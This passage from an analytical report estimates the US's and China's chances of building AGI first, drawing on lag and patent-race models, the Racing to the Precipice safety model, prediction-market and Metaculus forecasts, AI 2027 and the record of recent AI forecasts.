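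Gan sets δ at 10.6% a month to match a scenario from the AI Futures Project. If the lag returns towards six months at that rate but still changes by about 4 months in a typical year, its standard deviation levels off at 3.3 months. The follower then has about a 4% chance of being first, whether AGI is four or nine years away. Whether copying keeps the lag stable therefore matters at least as much as the size of the lag.

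A follower that relies on copying is also slow to catch a leader that has stopped, because there is less left to copy as the gap narrows. In Gan's main example, a follower six months behind gets 81% of its initial progress from copying and needs 12 months to catch up after the leader stops. A follower equally far behind but with as much compute as the leader needs only 4.4 months, because it can do more of its own research.

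A follower can overtake a leader that is still advancing only if its own research is faster than the leader's. In Gan's example, the follower's own research runs at only 13% of the leader's full speed, so the leader could slow down a lot and stay ahead. But Gan chose these numbers to fit the scenario and did not measure them. In a simpler version of the model, where the follower's own research speed stays constant and copying supplies half its progress, a leader six months ahead could pause for about eight months before the follower caught up.

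### A discovery that anyone could make

The lag model suits a goal that laboratories approach steadily. If AGI instead needs a new idea, the order may depend mostly on who happens to find it. Each country then has a hazard rate, the chance per month of making the discovery if nobody has made it yet. If the rates h_A and h_B are constant, country A's chance of being first is

h_A / (h_A + h_B)

Suppose the leader has 75% of the world's compute and the follower has 15%. If the hazard rate is proportional to compute, the leader's chance of building AGI first is 75/90, or 83%. If the rate is proportional to the square root of compute, as research speed is in both Gan's model and Cotra's, the chance is √75/(√75 + √15), or 69%. Using Epoch's estimates that the United States has 72% of the world's compute and China has 10%, the United States' chance is 88% under the first assumption and 73% under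 the second.

This formula doesn't include today's lag. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues point out in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that when past research has no effect on the present chance of discovery, nobody can pull ahead, so the contest isn't really a race. A head start then helps only if the discovery comes during it. If the leader had a 2% chance each month and searched alone for six months, it would have an 11% chance of finishing before the follower began.

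This is too extreme for AI, because better models can help researchers look for the new idea. Whoever finds it also has to turn it into a working system, which could take about three months, and a rival with more chips might copy the idea and finish first. If that happened half the time, the follower's 31% chance under the square-root rule would fall to about 15%. The follower could recover some of that loss by copying the leader's discoveries.

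### Several laboratories and an unclear finish

Under the square-root rule, five equal and independent laboratories have a combined hazard rate proportional to √(5 × their total compute). If both countries have five laboratories and the leader has five times the follower's compute, the leader's chance of being first is still 69%. If the leader merges its five into one programme and the follower doesn't, the leader's chance drops to 50%. This calculation exaggerates how much merging hurts the leader's chance, because real laboratories' work overlaps.

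In the lag model, a country finishes when its fastest laboratory does. If a country has three equally good laboratories, and their finishing dates vary independently with a standard deviation of 4 months, the first will finish on average 3.4 months before the average date for a single laboratory. If both countries have three such laboratories, neither gains on the other from this effect. But the standard deviation of each country's finishing date falls to about 3 months, so luck matters less and the leading country is more likely to finish first than if each country had one laboratory.

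People may also disagree about which country reached AGI first, because they define AGI differently. Suppose the result is disputed whenever the two countries reach AGI within three months of each other. In the four-year example, the leader is then clearly first 65% of the time, the follower is clearly first 13% of the time, and the result is disputed 22% of the time.

### When leaders pull away

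These calculations leave out how rivals react to each other. Economists have studied this since the 1980s, mostly in models of companies racing for a patent. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) finds that the leader tries harder than the follower, and that both try harder as the gap narrows. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) finds the same in a two-stage race. If AI companies behave this way, a lead tends to grow, but a follower that catches up can expect intense competition.

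In some models, a tiny head start decides the race. Fudenberg and colleagues model a patent that is worth pursuing for one company but not for two. If the leader can be sure of staying ahead, the follower knows that it will eventually have to give up, so it drops out at once. The follower may stay in if the research has several stages, because it could finish an early stage first and jump ahead, or if the leader sees the follower's progress only after a delay.

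AI differs from the patent race in ways that encourage followers to stay in the competition. Laboratories hide their unreleased models, and progress often comes in jumps. Second place also pays well. Moonshot, for example, had more customers than it could serve. Even a country that expected to lose the race to AGI would have good reasons to keep building models.

*Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) finds that the eventual winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. Who wins depends partly on how much each side values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it makes progress. A government that valued AGI far more than its rival did could therefore make up for some of its disadvantages.

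A follower can also gamble. In *Hail Mary Pass* (2023), a follower that isn't far behind stays in the contest and takes risks to catch up. Under the lag formula, if a gamble increases the yearly random change in the lag from 4 months to 6, the follower's chance of being ahead after four years rises from 23% to 31%. If the gamble also adds a month to the average lag, the chance is still 28%. A Chinese laboratory therefore has more reason than an American one to bet on an unproven method.

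### When followers leapfrog

*Leapfrogging in International Competition* (Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon, 1993) explains how a country can lose its lead by being good at the old technology. Ordinary progress comes from experience, so it strengthens the leader. A fundamentally new technology is at first worse than the old one for companies experienced with the old one, so the leader's companies have no reason to switch. Companies in a country with lower wages and less experience do switch, and they overtake the leader if the new technology has more potential. Britain's output per person was 27% higher than America's in 1870 and 35% lower in 1950.

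In this model, leapfrogging requires four conditions. The wage gap between countries must be large, the new technology must at first seem unproductive to experienced producers, experience with the old technology must be of little use with the new one, and the new technology must eventually be much better. The last three could hold if today's language models are the wrong route to AGI.

The wage condition fits AI badly, because chips are a major cost and are scarcer in China. But that scarcity might have a similar effect by pushing Chinese laboratories towards methods that need fewer chips. Brezis and colleagues also assume that experience stays inside a country, which is a bigger problem because AI methods spread abroad within months. American companies also have enough money to try a new approach while improving the old one. Leapfrogging is possible in AI, but any new lead would probably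 be short unless the method stayed secret.

### Rivalry and caution

A country can also lose its lead by being careful. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model teams that each have a capability c and choose a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds AI first, and the chance of disaster is then 1 − s. If every team knows the others' capabilities, the best team sets its safety at

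lead over the second team / enmity

up to a maximum of 1. Enmity runs from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where losing is as bad as a disaster. A team with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1 therefore accepts a 70% chance of disaster.

When two teams have full enmity and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster is 67%. It rises to 83% with five teams and falls to 42% with two teams at half the enmity. If two teams with full enmity know neither their own capability nor each other's, the chance is 50%. The percentages depend on an arbitrary scale, but the directions of these effects are plausible.

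In the version of the model where all capabilities are public, the most capable team always wins, because it gives up just enough safety to stay ahead. Rivalry therefore makes the outcome more dangerous without changing who is first. Real leaders may be more careful, and they may misjudge how close their rivals are. If the leader in the four-year example spent two months of its lead on safety work, the follower's chance of winning would rise from 23% to 31%.

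*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that each choose whether to pause or race towards superintelligence, with an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe from racing. The pressure to race is strongest when the countries are nearly level. When the gap is wider, the leader may prefer to pause while the follower races on in the hope of overtaking, and this is the case most likely to change who is first. If both countries consider the catastrophe bad enough, both pause.

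### Estimating σ

The size of the random changes is the hardest number to estimate in the lag model. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also improve less steadily. The yearly random change in cost equaled about six months of normal progress for transistors and about a year of normal progress for DNA sequencing. AI progress in one country could be just as irregular, but the lag between two countries would vary less if most of the random changes affected both.

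Epoch AI's scores allow a more direct estimate of China's lag, measured at each date as the time since an American model first scored higher than China's best model so far. On the scores from September 2026, the lag was 9.6 months at the start of 2024, 15.6 in July 2024, 3.6 at the start of 2025, 6.4 in July 2025, 8.5 at the start of 2026 and 6.6 in July 2026.

Those five half-yearly changes imply a σ of about 9 months a year, but the last three alone imply about 3. The assumed 4 months is therefore reasonable for the recent past but would have been much too low for 2024. In the four-year example with a six-month lag, the follower's chance would be 37% with a σ of 9 months and 16% with a σ of 3.

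Part of this movement comes from how the lag is measured. The margin of error on Kimi K3's score alone covers about four months of progress. The lag also grows between Chinese releases, so the result depends on the dates chosen. Both problems inflate the estimate of σ.

Estimates of the lag since 2025 have stayed between about four and nine months, as one would expect if copying pulled the lag back, but a free random walk could easily have stayed in that range for 18 months too. If the lag remains there until 2030, the copying model will look much more plausible. Knowing when laboratories finished training their models would help distinguish the two explanations sooner, because release delays of one to three months are about as large as the recent changes in the lag.

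## What forecasters and prediction markets say

The best-known forecasts of who will build AGI first are about companies rather than countries. They imply at least a 74% chance for the United States and at most a 26% chance for China, but they date from 2025, and only about 60 people contributed to each.

### From companies to countries

Metaculus is a website where people forecast events, earn points for accuracy and see everyone's answers combined into one probability. Metaculus' *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025) opened in August 2025. Manifold is a prediction market where people bet play money, and the price of each option works as a probability. Its closest equivalent is *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?*

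| Option | Metaculus, 2025 (61 forecasters) | Manifold, November 2025 (60 traders) |
|---|---|---|
| Google or its parent, Alphabet | 34.6% | 24% |
| OpenAI | 21.2% | 29% |
| Anthropic | 18.2% | 12% |
| xAI | in the remaining 26% | 10% |
| Meta | in the remaining 26% | 6% |
| Another company | in the remaining 26% | 10% |
| A government | in the remaining 26% | 9% |
| A university, non-profit or individual | in the remaining 26% | 0.7% |

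The American companies' combined percentage is a minimum for the United States, and the remainder is a maximum for China. On Metaculus, the top three companies total 74%, so the American chance could be anywhere from 74% to 100%. On Manifold, the five named American companies total 81%, which leaves at most about 20% for China.

We can use Manifold to narrow the Metaculus range. On Manifold, Meta and xAI together have about a quarter as much probability as the top three combined. If the same ratio held on Metaculus, they would have 18 of the remaining 26 points, leaving 8 for China and everyone else.

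No option names a Chinese developer, so China's chance is included in "another company" and the 9% for governments. "Another company" could be DeepSeek or Moonshot, but it could also be Amazon, Mistral or a start-up that doesn't exist yet. The figure for governments doesn't distinguish between China's and the United States'. If China accounted for half the probability of each option, its chance would be about 10%. People also tend to give a catch-all option a lower probability than the total they would give its contents if these were listed separately, so a list that named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and ByteDance might have produced a higher figure for China.

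Both figures predate Kimi K3. If nobody has built AGI by 2030, the Manifold question resolves to whoever has made the most progress, which probably favours today's leaders. The bounds also count Google DeepMind as American. If it counted as British, the American minimum on Metaculus would fall from 74% to about 39%.

### Forecasts of a government project

Metaculus also asks whether "the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI" will be "part of a government project". In mid-2026, 97 forecasters put the chance at 11%, while 129 forecasters gave an 87% chance that the group would be part of a for-profit corporation.

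The project could be American, so the 11% isn't China's chance. The figure has barely changed since the end of 2024, when 69 forecasters gave 12% to a "nationalized organization" in Metaculus' *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI*. The two phrases don't mean quite the same thing, since a state institute that had never been private would be a government project but not a nationalized organization.

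Metaculus also asks when, if ever, a "Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI" will start. The median answer from 91 forecasters was February 2028, well before the site's median date for AGI. That seems hard to reconcile with the 11% forecast. Forecasters may expect the project to pay companies to build AGI, as the US-China commission proposed, or to start too late to be first. Another possible reason is that different people answered the two questions.

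### When forecasters expect AGI

The date of AGI determines how long a country's lead has to last. Metaculus' main question on timing is "When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?" In mid-2026, the median forecast from about 1,900 forecasters was November 8, 2030. They put a quarter of the probability before late March 2028 and a quarter after October 2036.

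From December 2026, the American lead would have to last 16 months at the early end of that range, almost four years at the median and almost ten years at the late end. These periods are close to the one, four and nine years in the basic lag model, where a follower six months behind had a 7%, 23% and 31% chance, respectively, of being first.

To qualify, a single system has to pass a two-hour conversation test with judges who are trying to identify it as a machine, among other requirements. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* uses the same criteria, but its 23 traders expect AGI in 2036. Part of the difference is that Manifold shows an average, which a small chance of a very late date can make years later, while Metaculus shows a median.

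The Metaculus date also moves around a lot. In Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), it was April 2030 in early 2025, June 2033 by October 2025, and back in 2030 by mid-2026. Forecasters are not good at predicting these swings. In Metaculus' *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first* (2020), 81 people predicted the date that the site's top forecasters would give for AGI in July 2022. They could answer until about two months beforehand, but they guessed May 2035 and the answer was June 2030.

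The site's medians are not very consistent with each other either. Forecasters expect a "weakly general" AI, an easier standard, in September 2027, and superintelligence 28 months after that. This would put superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before their median date for the first general AI system. Medians of separate questions don't have to add up exactly, but superintelligence should not come before AGI.

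### Questions with misleading titles

Manifold's *Will China or the US announce 'AGI' first?* does not show which country is favored, despite its title, because it resolves to "yes" if either one announces AGI by the end of 2030. The market stood at 60%, which is the probability that anyone in the two countries makes a credible announcement by then, even one that scientists later reject. Only three people had traded on it.

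In November 2025, the 24 traders in Manifold's market *Where will the "AI revolution" first take place?* gave the United States 38%, China 22% and Singapore 6%. The market resolves to the first country whose economy grows at an annual rate of more than 30% for at least one quarter because of AI. A country could therefore build AGI first and still lose to a small, rich one that put it to use faster. Countries might also take a long time to grow that fast. On Metaculus, 35 forecasters expected the world economy to be growing by only about 7% a year five years after AGI.

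A third kind of question is about rankings. State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* predicts that a Chinese lab will overtake the American ones on a major leaderboard, such as Arena's or Artificial Analysis's. By July 2026 Chinese models had reached Arena's top five, but none had taken and held first place. A temporary lead on a leaderboard would be weak evidence about who will build AGI first.

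### Expert surveys and panels

There doesn't seem to be an expert survey that asks which country will build AGI first. The most obvious place for the question would be the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes its members as AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting world events). LEAP has asked them about topics such as benchmark scores and how much people use AI at work. A December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers asked when AI would pass various milestones, but apparently not in which country.

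AI systems could also forecast which country will build human-level AGI first. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. Nobody knows yet how well this ability carries over to less ordinary questions. About a year earlier, AI forecasters did much worse on conditional questions, the kind a government would most want to ask, such as how a ban on chip sales would change China's chance of being first.

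### AI 2027 and its revisions

A scenario describes one possible future in detail. It may be unlikely to come true in full, since every part would have to happen, but it can still be useful.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), the best-known scenario about this race, follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In the scenario, China has about 12% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026 and is about six months behind. Its government begins merging the country's AI research around DeepCent and gives the group almost half of China's AI compute. In early 2027 China steals OpenBrain's best model but stays a few months behind, and an American AI is the first to surpass human experts.

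AI 2027's figures for China's compute and its lag behind the United States were close to the real ones, but the merger of Chinese laboratories it described hasn't happened. The scenario can't be used to estimate how likely China is to be first, because it follows only its authors' best guess at each step. They have since said that 2027 was their most likely year for AGI and that their median dates were somewhat later.

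The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved several times. One milestone it uses is the automated coder, an AI so good that its developer would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had moved it to November 2027. Eli Lifland's median in the same post was January 2030, with a 10% chance that the milestone would not be reached until after October 2070.

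Then METR published its assessment of Anthropic. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI would probably be able to replace all of a company's AI researchers in 2027. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, assuming no major deliberate slowdown. The change surprised them, because three months earlier even Kokotajlo's model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as the one they infer from METR's report.

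If these forecasters are right, the American lead has to last only about a year, which would normally favor the United States. But they think China could probably steal the training recipe for a system built that soon, and maybe the weights as well. The lag model doesn't account for a theft that removes most of the lead at once.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

In May 2026 Anthropic published two scenarios for 2028. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and China can't match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China gains ground by using them more widely and selling them cheaply abroad. Anthropic warns in its introduction of China "even overtaking America", but China does not do so in the second scenario. An American company would probably build AGI first in either scenario.

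Anthropic doesn't say how likely either scenario is. They differ mainly in whether the US government adopts the policies Anthropic wants, including stricter chip controls and action against distillation. Parts of both have come true. In November the United States stopped Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad, as Anthropic had asked, but the best Chinese models were still only a few months behind.

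### What the forecasters have to gain

Most people who speak publicly about the race have an interest in how others see it. Anthropic wants tighter export controls, which seem more urgent if China is close behind. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China, so it benefits if Washington believes that China will catch up with or without them. President Trump's claim that the United States leads by at least a year reflects well on his own policies. Anthropic suspects that Chinese officials call export controls futile to influence American policy. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, wants the industry to pause, and predictions that AGI will arrive soon help its case.

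People on Metaculus and Manifold have less at stake because they forecast for points or play money, but this also gives them little reason to work hard on a question that may take years to settle. Metaculus doesn't plan to close its question about companies until the end of 2075.

Forecasts from people with a vested interest need checking, but they aren't necessarily wrong. The AI Futures Project has published evidence against its own scenario, AI 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that AI was progressing at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August, the group's estimate was 70–90%.

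### How accurate recent AI forecasts have been

Forecasters have mostly expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters and the general public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. When company leaders said something would happen in six months, it typically took between six and eighteen months.

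| What people forecast | Forecaster | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding test | Todd | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
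| AI solves a famous open maths problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median AI researcher | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd explains two of his mistakes. AI began improving faster in 2024, and he assumed a pace halfway between the old and new trends, but the new trend continued. He also didn't fully appreciate that going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can be as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so scores can rise quickly after a slow start.

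Forecasters did better in other checks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The same group was 20 points too low on a hacking benchmark. Among famous predictions, the usual error is expecting progress too soon. Of the five that AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled by September, four had failed because they were too early, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. So whether forecasters look too cautious or too excited depends on which forecasts we pick.

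It isn't clear whether to trust superforecasters or subject experts more. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament in 2022 with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

Both kinds of error are worse when people are too sure of themselves. The researcher Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website for ranges that they were 90% sure contained the right answer. On one question, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half of them could be right, whatever happened (Carlini, 2025, *Forecasting AI 2025 update*).

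### Forecasts of how fast China would catch up

Very few forecasts of how far Chinese models lag behind American ones can be checked yet. One from May 2026 extrapolated that a Chinese model would match OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in about February 2027, roughly ten months after GPT-5.5's release on April 23 (LLM Stats, *Model Comparison*). The Chinese model Kimi K3 came out on July 16, less than three months after GPT-5.5, and the next day Artificial Analysis (2026) rated the two as comparable on its index. By that measure, the forecast date was about seven months too late.

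On other measures the forecast hadn't failed by July, since K3 was still behind an even older OpenAI model on Epoch's index and did badly in hacking tests by UK AISI and CAISI. But an error of seven months is bigger than K3's lag on Epoch's index. The next forecast of this kind that can be checked is scaling01's projection that Chinese models will match Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027.

Before Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came out, the usual estimate was that China was six to 12 months behind the United States, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Some observers then overcorrected. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, published a report called "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Epoch's estimate of a 4.4-month lag for K3 is between the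 two views, and Epoch had most of the evidence for a shrinking lag before K3 came out.

### What the record implies about confidence

The two main forecasting errors of 2026 have opposite implications for the race. If AI improves faster than people expect, AGI comes sooner and China has less time to catch up. If Chinese laboratories catch up faster than people expect, China's chance is higher. The forecasting record therefore doesn't clearly favour either country, but it is a good reason to be less confident about both countries' chances.

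One way to allow for this is to ask how likely it is that the reasoning behind a forecast is badly wrong. Suppose someone concludes that the United States has a 90% chance of being first, but there is a one-in-five chance that the reasoning is no better than a coin toss. The adjusted chance is

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%

With a one-in-three chance of such a mistake, the figure would be about 77%. Nobody can work out the right adjustment from past results, because no forecast of which country will build AGI first has been resolved yet.
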